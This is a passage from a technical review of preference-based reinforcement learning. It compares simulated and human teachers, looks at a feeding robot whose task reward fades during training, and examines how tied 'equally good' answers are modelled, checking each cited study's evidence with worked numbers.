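In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared an oracle teacher with a crowd. They trained the two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using 1,000 labels per task. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority's answer became the label. The scores below are again fractions of what a policy trained on the true reward achieved.

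| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After the first round: crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After the first round: oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| After the last round: crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round: oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

In the first round, the crowd and the oracle judged the same clips, and the crowd's labels led to better policies in all three tasks. After the last round, the policies trained on the oracle's labels were better. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide the robot once its behaviour is close to the target.

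Random errors like the Mistake teacher's can't explain the crowd's poor result. If 50 people each got 14% of the answers wrong independently, the chance of a majority being wrong on the same pair would be far below one in a million. A majority can still disagree with the oracle if people are guessing because the clips are too close to judge, or if many of them share a view that differs from the hidden reward.

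The labellers' shared views probably contributed to the gap. It was largest for standing, the easiest task to learn, where the crowd's labels also agreed least with the oracle's. The robot that learned to "walk" from the crowd's labels actually ran, with both feet leaving the ground. If guessing were the main problem, training only on pairs with high agreement among the labellers should have improved the policies. It did not meaningfully improve them, although leaving out close pairs can itself do harm. The score also favours the oracle because it comes from the same reward as the oracle's labels, so the robot trained by the crowd may have scored lower partly because it learned a different way of standing that the crowd preferred.

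People can also teach less well than a program for reasons other than wrong labels. Christiano and colleagues found that in seven Atari games, people's answers often worked only about as well as a set of computed answers 40% smaller. They suggest that human error, disagreement between contractors and the uneven rate at which the contractors worked may have contributed. When contractors label in a burst, their answers cover only what the learner is doing at that time. *B-Pref*'s simulated teachers answer on schedule, so they can't reproduce this effect.

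A learning method can reduce people's errors by showing them clips that are easier to judge. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), an expert user trained simulated robots with PEBBLE and with a new method. On the harder tasks, the user skipped fewer queries and answered more accurately with the new method. The Mistake teacher reverses 10% of its answers whatever the method shows it, so a benchmark that relies on it doesn't measure this benefit when comparing methods.

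Simulated teachers seem to be good substitutes for people when the task is simple. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a study of another new method with 16 people. In a task where a cart swings a pole upright, using 48 answers, the method performed consistently across human and simulated teachers. But anyone can see whether a pole is upright, so this is weak evidence about tasks in which people overlook details or disagree about what matters.

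In *Decomposition and Foresight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to compare how people and simulated teachers choose and how the resulting agents behave. They built HPBRL, a prototype in which an agent learns from people's preferences, and ran a study with 18 users split across conditions. With so few people in each condition, the study can detect only large differences.

Some tests with people lead them to answer more like the oracle. The five volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) saw each clip's true return above the video, to use when they couldn't decide, and the instructions discouraged ties. On close pairs, where Metcalf and colleagues' crowd may have been guessing, these volunteers could choose the clip with the higher return. According to the paper, most of them still preferred the lower-scoring clip in some comparisons because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy,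 but the paper gives no count.

### From comparing two clips to approving one

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) applies the *B-Pref* teachers well outside their original setting. Each user calls a single clip good or bad. The paper's method, PREC, groups users who seem to want the same thing and trains one policy per group. A manufacturer then has a few policies to check for safety instead of one for every customer.

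All 30 users in the experiments are programs. Each one gives a clip a score $S$ between 0 and 1, using its own weights to combine three qualities such as stability and energy efficiency. It calls the clip good if $S$ is above 0.5. Kim and colleagues then choose one of the five *B-Pref* faults at random for each label. Their lighter setting changes 16% of the labels, and their heavier setting changes 28%.

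| Fault | In *B-Pref* | In Kim and colleagues' version | Lighter / heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoc | Depends on the gap between two clips | Depends on the gap between $S$ and 0.5 | β = 1 / 0.5 |
| Myopic | Later steps count more | Later steps count more | factor 0.9 / 0.85 |
| Mistake | Reverses the choice | Swaps good and bad | 10% / 20% |
| Skip | Discards two poor clips | Discards any label at random | 10% / 25% |
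| Equal | Two clips are about as good | One clip is close to the 0.5 line | within 0.1 / 0.2 |

Mixing the faults improves on testing them one at a time, but some of the faults have changed meaning. Skipping no longer depends on what the clip shows, so it only makes the dataset smaller. A label of 0.5 now marks a borderline clip, whereas in *B-Pref* it could mean two clips were equally excellent.

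The Stoc fault has changed most, because β = 1 now applies to a much smaller scale. A score can never be more than 0.5 away from the line, so even a perfect clip has only a 62% chance of being called good. The fault affects a fifth of all labels and makes 38% to 50% of those wrong. In the lighter setting, where 16% of all labels are changed, this accounts for 8 to 10 percentage points, so at least about half of the changed labels come from a nearly random choice.

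Kim and colleagues found that PREC's policies mostly kept their lead over the alternatives in both settings, both for the average user and for the 30% who were worst served. But this mixture of faults suits a method that pools users. Each label gets its own random fault, so the errors of different users tend to cancel out within a group. If some users were always myopic, PREC might group them by that habit instead of by what they want.

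The simulated users also never change their standards, whereas most of Yu and colleagues' crowdworkers did when rating single clips. Kim and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for every user and every clip. They name real human preferences and physical robots as the next step.

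## A feeding robot with a separate task reward

The designer of a feeding robot knows that the spoon has to reach the mouth, but cannot know how much speed or pressure a particular diner will tolerate. In Liu and Chen's method, from *Task Decoupling in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), the designer therefore writes a rough reward for the task, and the robot learns the diner's preferences from comparisons. Liu and Chen tested the method in the *Assistive Gym* feeding scene with the error-prone teachers from *B-Pref*, and they claim that it withstands bad answers better than ordinary preference learning does.

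The idea is sensible, but the evidence for robustness is weaker than it appears from the list of teachers, because only one of the five imperfect teachers is sure to give many wrong answers in this task.

### A task reward that fades

Like PrefPPO and PEBBLE, the two methods tested in *B-Pref*, Liu and Chen's method trains three reward networks and asks the teacher about the pairs on which they disagree most. Each network learns from its own random resample of the answers, and the average of their outputs is the learned reward $\hat r$. Liu and Chen changed the reward that trains the policy:

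$$r_{\text{train}}=\lambda_t\,r_{\text{task}}+\hat r,\qquad r_{\text{task}}=-d,\qquad \lambda_t=\lambda_0\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the spoon to the mouth, $t$ is the current training step and $T$ is the last one. The weight $\lambda$ starts at $\lambda_0$, falls to $\lambda_0/2$ midway through training and reaches zero at the end. Liu and Chen added the task term to PrefPPO with $\lambda_0 = 1$ and to PEBBLE with $\lambda_0 = 15$.

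Wrong answers can distort the learned reward but not the distance term. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot, for example, learned a reward that kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, the learned reward is +10 and the distance term is −10λ. Their sum is 10(1 − λ), and the total at the mouth is 0, so the robot does better to stop at the mouth when λ is above 1. λ stays above 1 for the first 93% of training if it starts at 15, but is never above 1 if it starts at 1. This example assumes that both rewards have the same scale, which the method doesn't guarantee.

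The direct protection therefore ends before training does, and the learned reward alone shapes the policy from then on. The task term may have a longer-lasting benefit through the episodes that the teacher sees. If the robot reaches the mouth early in training, the teacher can compare episodes in which food goes in, falls off or arrives too fast. Without the task term, many early answers would compare episodes in which the arm waves far from the face.

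This matters more here because each query shows two whole episodes instead of two short clips. Liu and Chen reason that a person can judge a feeding only after the robot finishes it. But a standard episode in *Assistive Gym* has 200 steps and lasts 20 seconds, so a single answer gives the networks very little information about which moment decided it.

Liu and Chen reduce the task reward's weight during training because distance only approximates the task, and a large weight throughout could bias the final behaviour. They also tried exponential schedules, which shrink the weight by a fixed fraction at every step. At one part in 100,000, the weight halves about every 69,000 steps, and at one part in a million, about every 693,000. Training lasted 16 million steps for PrefPPO and 8 million for PEBBLE, so the faster schedule removed the task reward almost at once. Liu and Chen conclude that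 the task reward should stay in effect for a long time, which favours the linear schedule or the slower exponential one.

They didn't try a weight that never fades, so the experiments don't show that fading helps. They also found that the starting weight needs careful adjustment. In a simulation, a researcher can try several weights and keep the one with the highest true return. A real diner can't provide the true return, and trying each weight would mean repeating the training with them.

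### What the simulated diner wants

The teacher's hidden reward has two parts, a task reward and a preference reward. In Erickson and colleagues' original simulator, the task reward covered approaching the mouth and delivering food, and the preference reward covered only comfort. Liu and Chen added distance and successful feeding to the preference reward and raised most of the other weights.

| Item in the diner's preference reward | Original weight | Liu and Chen's weight |
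|---|---:|---:|
| Distance from the spoon to the mouth | none | 0.5 |
| Food reaching the mouth (a bonus) | none | 0.5 |
| Speed of the robot's hand | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Force applied away from the mouth | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| High force near the mouth | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Food spilled on the person | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Food entering the mouth at speed | 1.0 | 10 |

Distance now appears in the robot's task term, the diner's preferences, and the simulator's task reward, which makes up the rest of the true return. A robot can therefore raise its preference return just by bringing the spoon closer, without learning anything about comfort from the teacher.

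The overlap can reverse a diner's expected preference. If the spoon starts half a metre from the mouth and approaches in a straight line at a steady speed, the distances at each step add up to about 5 metres over two seconds (20 steps) and about 15 metres over six seconds. With a weight of 0.5, the diner's penalty is 5 points larger for the slow approach.

The speed penalty doesn't make up for this. In Erickson and colleagues' formula, the penalty at each step is the speed of the hand. At ten steps per second, the speeds add up to ten times the length of the path, however long the movement takes. If Liu and Chen kept that formula, both approaches therefore have the same total speed penalty. The simulated diner prefers the quick spoon unless the food also enters the mouth faster, and the robot can avoid that by braking over the last few centimetres. Someone nervous about a metal arm moving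 quickly towards their face would not share these preferences.

This makes the experiment a weak test of whether the robot can learn a preference that conflicts with the task. In the example, the rough task reward and the diner's reward both favour speed. This doesn't make the labels wrong by the experiment's own standard.

### What the training runs showed

Liu and Chen used each learning algorithm to train the robot, a simulated Baxter, from the true reward, from distance alone, from preferences alone, and from distance and preferences together. In the two conditions with preferences, an oracle teacher answered 50,000 queries. They repeated each condition three times and plotted the mean and standard deviation of three scores throughout training.

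*Task success* is the share of feedings that meet the simulator's criterion. It does not measure comfort. According to Liu and Chen, the combined method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward and better than using preferences alone, while distance alone seemed useless. That last result is an important control because it rules out the distance term as the sole explanation for the combined method's performance.

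*True return* is the total hidden reward, including both the task and the preferences. Liu and Chen draw the same conclusion for this score. Because it combines gains from feeding and comfort, it can't show which of the two narrowed the gap. The paper plots the curves on an axis from −400 to 100 but gives no final values.

*Preference return* leaves out the simulator's task reward, so it should be the best evidence of personalisation. Liu and Chen again report an improvement over learning from preferences alone. But preference return still overlaps with the task reward, so part of any improvement could come from shorter distances and more food delivered. Separate curves for force, spills and speed would have shown how much the robot learned about comfort.

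All of these claims rest on three runs. If a method failed completely in one run out of five, all three runs would still succeed about half the time. Liu and Chen don't state the number of runs for the comparison between imperfect teachers.

They report that the combined method still performed well with every imperfect teacher, using either algorithm. That is encouraging, but good performance isn't the same as robustness. A robot that ignored its teacher would be perfectly robust, because wrong answers would change nothing. Measuring robustness requires comparing how much each method's performance drops when an erring teacher replaces the oracle, and the paper doesn't quantify these drops. It would also help to know how well the combined method performs with a teacher who answers at random, because if it performs almost as well, the teacher's answers contribute little.

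The large number of answers also makes the test easier. The Mistake teacher reverses about 5,000 of its 50,000 answers. PEBBLE produces 40,000 episodes of 200 steps each during training, and each answer compares two episodes, so an episode appears in 2.5 comparisons on average. Other answers about the same episode can therefore often offset a wrong one.

No diner could supply that many answers. Watching 50,000 pairs of 20-second episodes side by side would take 278 hours. If the robot instead fed the diner in every episode, that would take 100,000 spoonfuls. At 50 spoonfuls a meal and three meals a day, the diner would need 22 months, and the robot would still be learning for most of that time.

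### How often the teachers were wrong

Liu and Chen changed one setting at a time, as Lee and colleagues did in *B-Pref*. But Liu and Chen's teachers judge whole episodes, whose returns span a much wider range, so the same settings can have very different effects.

| Teacher | Changed setting | Effect on feeding episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none (β = ∞, γ = 1) | Always picks the higher return |
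| Noisy | β = 1 | Errs in 27% of answers at a gap of 1 point, 0.7% at 5 points and 0.005% at 10 |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses 10% of answers at any gap |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ = 0.1 | Drops pairs in which both episodes are very poor |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ = 0.1 | Calls a tie within a band that widens during training |
| Myopic | γ = 0.99 | Gives the first step 14% of the weight of the last |

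The *Noisy* teacher probably makes few errors. When two returns differ by 10 points, it picks the worse episode with probability $1/(1+e^{10})$, or about once in 22,000 answers. Returns in this task extend over hundreds of points, so most random pairs differ by much more than 10. If these differences follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation σ well above 1, the share of wrong answers is roughly 0.55/σ. A standard deviation of 50 points gives about 1%. The true rate is probably higher, because the program tends to select pairs on which its networks disagree, and those pairs often have similar returns. Still, the Noisy teacher would match the Mistake teacher's error rate only if the standard deviation were about 5 points.

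For the teacher to err 10% of the time, β would have to be 0.22 at a gap of 10 points and 0.044 at a gap of 50. A researcher who wants a certain amount of noise therefore has to choose β after looking at the returns. With β fixed at 1, the Noisy teacher is close to an oracle, erring mainly on episodes with nearly equal returns. Those errors can still do some harm, since an optimiser may need close pairs to be ranked correctly, as Bakshi and Bose's drawer-opening experiment suggested.

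Liu and Chen measure the *Equal* teacher's threshold from the minimum return. The teacher calls a tie when

$$|R(A)-R(B)|<\delta_{\text{equal}}\,(R_{\text{avg}}-R_{\min}),$$

where $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current policy's average return. Subtracting the minimum makes sense here, because feeding returns are negative early in training, and a tenth of a negative average would be a negative threshold, which no pair could fall within. But it also makes the band widen as the robot improves. With a minimum of −300, the band is 5 points when the average return is −250 and 35 points when the average is +50.

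The teacher thus tells fewer episodes apart just when the robot should be learning the finer points of comfort. By Liu and Chen's weights, 35 points equal 14 units of the spilling cost, or 3.5 units of the cost for food entering the mouth at speed. If a trained policy's returns have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 90% of pairs of its episodes would be ties. A human diner would probably do the opposite, comparing clumsy attempts loosely and noticing small differences once the feeding goes smoothly.

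It isn't clear what a tie teaches the networks. The description of the Equal teacher says that a tie should count as half a preference for each episode, which would pull the two fitted returns together. The printed loss, however, has only two terms:

$$L=-\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1\{A\succ B\}\ln P(A\succ B)+\mathbf 1\{B\succ A\}\ln P(B\succ A)\big].$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the teacher gives that answer and 0 otherwise. For a tie, both terms are zero, so the answer has no effect, just as if the query had been skipped. Under this formula, the Equal teacher therefore only discards close pairs.

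The difference matters most late in training. Suppose one episode is worth 50 points and another, with more pressure on the lip, is worth 20. A half-and-half label would teach the networks to rate them the same, while discarding the pair would preserve any difference they had already learned. The paper doesn't make clear which rule Liu and Chen used, though their released code would. A good result for the Equal teacher therefore isn't evidence that the method handles ties well, because it may show only that the method can work without some of the teacher's answers.

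The *Skip* teacher is milder still, dropping a pair only if both returns are within $\delta_{\text{skip}}(R_{\text{avg}}-R_{\min})$ of the minimum. With the same minimum of −300, both episodes must score below −295 when the average is −250, and below −265 when the average is +50. Few new episodes will be that bad later in training. The teacher skips some comparisons between early failures and answers everything else correctly.

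The *Myopic* teacher puts slightly more weight on the end of an episode. The final second carries 11% of the total weight, compared with 5% if every step counted equally. At *B-Pref*'s setting of 0.9, it would carry 65%. This teacher can repeatedly misjudge episodes in which something went wrong early, such as a collision on the way to the mouth, and the networks can learn to make the same error. It is the only one of the five teachers whose mistakes follow a pattern in the robot's behaviour, so a test with 0.9 would have been informative.

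The main evidence that the method can withstand a substantial share of wrong labels therefore comes from the Mistake teacher. Its errors are random, so they are relatively easy to average out over 50,000 answers.

### A later test with a tenth of the answers

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, reran Liu and Chen's method as a baseline for their own, PbARL. They used a simulated Jaco arm and 5,000 queries per task and type of user, instead of 50,000. Their three simulated users weighed the same comfort costs differently. For example, the cautious user weighted the speed cost four times as heavily as the impatient one.

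PbARL starts from a policy that can already feed a person and leaves it unchanged. It adds a second network that adjusts each action before the arm carries it out. Training balances keeping each action close to what the original policy proposed with following the learned reward's ranking of the possible actions. The robot therefore keeps its knowledge of the task permanently, whereas Liu and Chen's task reward fades to zero. Wang and colleagues also tested simple fine-tuning, which uses the learned reward to retrain the original policy directly.

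The table shows the percentage of successful feedings in 500 new test scenarios.

| Method | Neutral user | Cautious user | Impatient user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original policy, not personalised | 92 | 90 | 89 |
| Liu and Chen's method | 41 | 42 | 39 |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | 73 | 69 | 75 |
| PbARL | 88 | 83 | 84 |

Liu and Chen's method also scored only 0.5 to 3.3 points above the original policy on preference return, while PbARL gained about 40 points. Liu and Chen's method did worse in the other two tasks, with success rates of 29% to 35% in helping a person drink and 21% to 24% in scratching an itch. Wang and colleagues blame the smaller number of queries. That is plausible, since the method learns to feed from scratch, while PbARL begins with a policy already trained for 16 million steps.

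The teacher may also help explain the low success rate. Liu and Chen's teacher judged episodes by the total reward, including the task reward. Wang and colleagues describe a teacher that used only the preference reward, which in their version has no bonus for food reaching the mouth. Once the task term has faded, a robot trained on such answers earns little reward for delivering food. It can do well by holding a full spoon still beside the mouth, which keeps the distance short and avoids speed, force and spills. If so, more queries might not help, because even correct answers would do little to encourage feeding.

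The drop after simple fine-tuning supports the same conclusion, because that robot started at about 90% and lost 14 to 21 percentage points when it trained on the learned reward alone. In Liu and Chen's schedule, the robot also relies increasingly on the learned reward towards the end of training. Their method therefore probably needs answers that cover the whole task, even though it is meant to separate the task from the preferences.

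The preference returns also call for caution because Wang and colleagues computed them with the learned reward model, so a policy that exploits an error in that model would score well. More importantly for Liu and Chen's claim, Wang and colleagues tested how the method copes with few answers but report no experiment with deliberately wrong labels.

They then tested feeding with people. Eight volunteers, with an average age of 28, each gave 200 answers. They gave ten after watching the real arm perform both movements and 190 after watching videos. Each volunteer then tried the original policy, the fine-tuned policy and PbARL three times each, in random order, and rated them from 1 to 5. The volunteers did not try Liu and Chen's method.

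The volunteers rated PbARL highest for satisfaction and personalisation. They found the fine-tuned robot more personalised than the original but not significantly more satisfying, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it sometimes stopped too far from the mouth. Eight people are too few for firm conclusions, and the volunteers may differ a lot from people who need help to eat. But the ratings support Liu and Chen's starting point, that a robot has to get the task right before how it does the task matters much.

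### What part the person plays

Liu and Chen recruited no diners, and a program answered all their queries. Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, say the scripted teacher reduces the need for human feedback during training. But such a teacher can't answer anything until someone writes the diner's full reward, which is what the robot is supposed to learn. Liu and colleagues raise the same objection to the whole field in their comparison of human and simulated teachers, because unsolved real-world problems come without a simulated teacher.

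The diner's body in the simulation also does very little. Erickson and colleagues offer two versions of the person. In the *static* version, the person tries to hold still, though the simulator may add a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of movement. In the *active* version, the person has a separate policy, trained alongside the robot's on the same reward. Liu and Chen describe no policy for the person, so their diner was apparently static.

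Erickson and colleagues found that, across five tasks, the best robot's success rate was on average 30.4 percentage points higher with an active person than with a static one. An active person with an itch under the arm, for instance, can turn the arm so the robot can reach it. In feeding, the best robot's success rate rose from 88% with a static person to 99% with an active one, but the Baxter's average reward hardly changed, going from 108.5 to 108.3. Leaving out the person's movements may therefore not have distorted the results much for this robot and task.

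Whether being fed counts as collaboration depends on what the diner can do. *Style-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Bonyani, Soleymani and Wang, 2024) presents a very similar combination of a rough task reward and a learned one as a method for human–robot collaboration. But a person who only holds still is not collaborating with the robot. Liu and Chen's experiment is better described as personalised assistance, because the person can contribute only by saying which service was better.

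Qin and colleagues' experiments come closer to a shared task. A separate policy controls the simulated person, whose reward differs from the robot's. The robot starts with only the task reward, while the person's reward also depends on spills and force. The robot predicts the person's next movements and estimates the person's priorities from recorded behaviour. It avoids contradictory answers because it asks no questions, but it assumes that behaviour reveals what the person wants. The person is also still a program that learns to maximise a fixed reward.

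A diner who moves would also make preference labels harder to interpret. A hurried spoon may deliver the food cleanly if the diner leans forward to meet it, but spill if the diner turns to speak to someone. The diner may then prefer the hurried spoon in one comparison and reject it in the next. Both answers can be right, because the outcome depended on the diner's movements as well as the robot's. A reward model might learn this if its input includes the position of the diner's head at each step. With data on the arm alone, it would have to treat the answers as contradictory.

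## Learning from "equally good" answers

Liu and Chen's feeding experiment left it unclear whether a tie pulled the rewards of two episodes together or had no effect. How ties are treated can matter a lot, because they sometimes make up most of the data. *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used *B-Pref*'s tie-giving teacher in ten simulated control tasks. The teacher labeled about 5% of the pairs equal in one task and more than 95% in another.

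A program can force the teacher to choose, discard ties, code them as 0.5, or treat them as a third outcome with its own probability. Researchers disagree about which is best, partly because people can mean different things by "equal".

### Four treatments of a tie

*Forcing a choice* is the original rule. In his review, Bradley excludes ties and "no preference" judgements from the basic model. Someone who has to choose between two clips they can't tell apart will pick each about half the time. If P is the model's probability of A, an answer for A pulls the model by 1 − P and an answer for B pulls it by −P. These average 0.5 − P, which is also the pull of a tie coded 0.5. *Coding a tie as 0.5* therefore gives the average result of forced guessing without the random variation.

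But people who feel unsure can still choose the better clip more often than chance. If they choose it 60% of the time while feeling that they are guessing, the model would learn from many forced answers that the clips differ in reward by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Offering them a tie loses that information.

*Discarding the tie* does not change the fitted difference. This avoids making assumptions about the two clips, but it wastes the time the person spent watching them.

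*A third outcome* needs a new model. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains the one that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967. A judge estimates the difference between two options with some error, and declares a tie if the estimate is within a threshold δ of zero. If Δ is the true difference, $\hat R(A)-\hat R(B)$ in the notation used for clips, then

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-\Delta}},\qquad P(B\succ A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta+\Delta}},$$

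and the remaining probability goes to a tie:

$$P(\text{tie})=(e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A\succ B)\,P(B\succ A).$$

With δ = 0, ties never happen and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. With δ = 1, the probabilities are as follows.

| Difference Δ | A preferred | Tie | B preferred |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Unlike the 0.5 code, this model can distinguish agreement that two clips are alike from disagreement about which is better. With δ fixed at 1, four answers for A and six ties give an estimated difference of 0.91, while seven answers for A and three for B give 1.43. If the program also learns δ, the lack of ties in the second set will lower δ, so the program learns about the judge as well as the clips.

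Davidson's 1970 alternative makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two options' probabilities of winning. It has no explicit threshold, but ties are again most likely when the options are equally good.

### An "About Equal" option for robots

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) let the person teaching a robot answer "About Equal", and used the Rao–Kupper formula to model the probability of that answer. They also changed how the robot picks its questions, because the usual rule tended to produce pairs of options that were too similar to tell apart.

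That rule, *volume removal*, looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate rewards. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, if the person has to choose, showing two identical trajectories is an optimal question under this rule, although the answer teaches the robot nothing. They replaced it with *information gain*:

$$I=H(\text{answer})-\mathbb E_{\text{reward}}\big[H(\text{answer}\mid\text{reward})\big].$$

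$H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's reward. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally plausible. If the two trajectories are identical, both terms are one bit, so the gain is zero. If one reward makes answer A almost certain and the other makes B almost certain, the first term is still one bit but the second is nearly zero, so the robot gains almost one bit. The person also finds this question easy to answer.

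In simulations with 100 different reward functions, the "About Equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning. Part of the benefit could have come from avoiding bad guesses, so Bıyık and colleagues repeated the simulations with the "About Equal" answers discarded. Keeping those answers improved learning in tasks where a car drove, a robot tossed an object and an arm reached past obstacles. It made very little difference in a fourth, more abstract system.

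The simulated people declared ties using the same formula that the robot used to interpret them, which is the most favourable case for using ties. In a harder test, each simulated person had a different threshold for declaring a tie, between 0 and 2, and the robot had to learn it. Allowing ties then helped less but was still better than forcing a choice.

The user study, with 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 on a real Fetch robot, did not let participants answer "equally good". They had to choose one trajectory each time and then say whether they could tell the two apart. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier. This supports choosing questions by information gain, but it doesn't show that ties from real people improve the learned reward.

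### A squared penalty for ties

Liu and colleagues' method, MTPL, fits choices with the usual cross-entropy loss and adds a penalty when the model scores two tied clips differently:

$$L=L_{\text{choices}}+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{ties}}\big[(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B))^2\big].$$

The constant α was usually 0.05. The penalty and the 0.5 code both pull the difference towards zero, but with different strengths. Under the 0.5 code, a tie's pull is P − 0.5, which never exceeds 0.5 however far apart the model scores the clips. The squared penalty's pull is twice the difference times the tie's weight, so it keeps growing as the difference grows.

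| Fitted difference | 0.5 code | Rao–Kupper, δ = 1 | Squared, weight 0.05 | Squared, weight 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.3 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 60 |

A strong pull toward equality is useful if the tie is right and the model is badly wrong, but if the tie is the mistake, the squared penalty does the most damage where the model was most sure of a difference. Suppose the spoon presses on the diner's lip in clip B but not in clip A. Nine answers favour A, and one person with a poor view calls the clips equal. Coding the tie as 0.5 gives a difference of 2.9 between the clips. A squared penalty with a weight of 0.05 gives 3.3, so the mistake does slightly less harm than it does with the 0.5 code. With a weight of 1, the difference shrinks to 1.1.

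The printed formula averages over choices and ties separately, so the actual weight of each tie depends on how rare ties are. A tie's weight relative to one choice is α times the number of choices, divided by the number of ties. This is 0.05 when there are equal numbers of each, but about 1 in the task where only 4.65% of the answers were ties. A mistaken tie therefore does the most harm when there are few other ties.

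Averaging the loss separately for ties and choices also has an advantage. If 380 of 400 answers are ties, a program that codes ties as 0.5 and pools all the answers gets 95% of its labels from pairs that push it toward giving both options the same reward. Under MTPL's formula, the 20 choices keep their full share of the loss.

### What the gains amount to

Liu and colleagues added MTPL to PEBBLE, RUNE, MRN and SeqRank. RUNE explores where the reward model is uncertain, MRN takes into account how the learned reward affects the policy's value estimates, and SeqRank infers extra comparisons from a chain of answers. The team ran each combination five times on each task, with 200 to 1,000 simulated answers per run.

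The average true return rose in all 40 combinations of method and task. Many of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. In one task, PEBBLE's average rose from 538 to 651, but the standard deviations were 288 and 393. Still, gains in all 40 combinations would be very unlikely if the method did nothing. However, Liu and colleagues lowered α for six of the combinations, and a robot's owner couldn't tune it that way without knowing the true return.

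The reported average gain of 27.34% excludes two of the ten tasks, which had extreme values. A few large gains still raise that average, and the median of the 32 results is about 17%.

Liu and colleagues report a gain of 40,490% on one of the two omitted tasks, *Point_mass_easy*, in which a program has to guide a ball to a target in the middle of a square. The four original methods scored between 0.84 and 1.61, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 897. Because the gain is divided by a starting score close to 1, any success produces a huge percentage. PEBBLE's score rose from 1.25 to 677. If it had started at 10, which is still a complete failure, the same final score would have been a gain of less than 6,700%.

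The improvement is real and large. The original methods reached less than 0.2% of the score obtained with the true reward, and with MTPL they reached between 18% and 80%. The gain on the other omitted task, *Hopper_hop*, is less impressive. PEBBLE's average rose from 0.17 to 20.33, a gain of 11,860%, but the policy trained on the true reward averaged 254. PEBBLE's standard deviation with MTPL was 40.46, which is consistent with one run scoring about 100 and four scoring almost nothing.

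Ties probably help so much in *Point_mass_easy* because they let the model apply the teacher's few choices to more clips. If A beats B, and B ties with C, then A should also beat C. So one comparison between a success and a failure can rank the success above every other failure tied with that failure. Ties alone can't rank clips, since a model that gives every clip the same score satisfies every tie.

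In Liu and colleagues' example of a tie, two balls stop at different places outside the target, and both earn a true reward of zero. The simulated teacher rates them equal only because its reward gives no credit for near misses. A person might well prefer the ball that stopped closer, so people might give far fewer ties in this task and more useful choices.

It is unclear whether the original methods discarded ties or labeled them 0.5, because Liu and colleagues say that earlier methods largely ignored ties but also describe 0.5 as the label for a tie. So the gains could come from using ties at all or from the squared penalty in particular. The experiments also do not test the harm a mistaken tie could do, because every simulated tie was correct to within the threshold.

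### Choosing pairs that people can tell apart

Another approach is to ask fewer questions that end in a tie. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for *offline* learning, where the robot has a fixed set of recordings and can't practise to produce new ones. Mu's earlier S-EPOA looked for clearer pairs by first training the robot in distinct behaviours, which requires practice.

CLARIFY trains a network, the encoder, to turn each clip into 16 numbers that act as its coordinates on a map. One part of the training moves two clips apart if the teacher could choose between them and together if the teacher couldn't. A second part takes two pairs in which the teacher made a choice. It moves the two chosen clips closer together, does the same for the two rejected clips, and moves each chosen clip away from the other pair's rejected clip. This creates regions of better and worse clips on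 the map. Any two such pairs can form a training example, so the encoder gets more examples from few answers.

The program then looks at the distances between clips in the pairs it has already asked about. It draws new pairs mostly from the distances at which clear answers were more common than unclear ones, and selects those on which its reward models disagree most. Picking only the distances with the highest share of clear answers worked worse. In a task where an arm turns a dial, success fell from 77.5% to 61.3%, probably because the chosen pairs were too similar.

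In these simulations, the teacher refused to choose between two clips if their rewards differed by less than 50% or 70% of the average clip's reward. CLARIFY had the highest average score in 17 of 18 comparisons with five other methods. It also asked far more questions that the teacher could answer. For dial turning, the teacher could answer 76% of CLARIFY's questions, compared with 32% of those from OPRL, which picks pairs by disagreement alone.

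The human test used the two-legged walking robot, with 100 queries per run and three runs per method.

| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---:|---:|
| Queries that people answered with a choice | 63% | 53% |
| Choices that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Average true return | 421 | 266 |

Out of 100 queries, CLARIFY therefore got about 55 correct choices and 8 wrong ones, while OPRL got about 36 correct and 18 wrong. Having fewer wrong answers seems to matter more than having extra choices, since the ten-percentage-point difference in answered queries is not much larger than the variation between runs.

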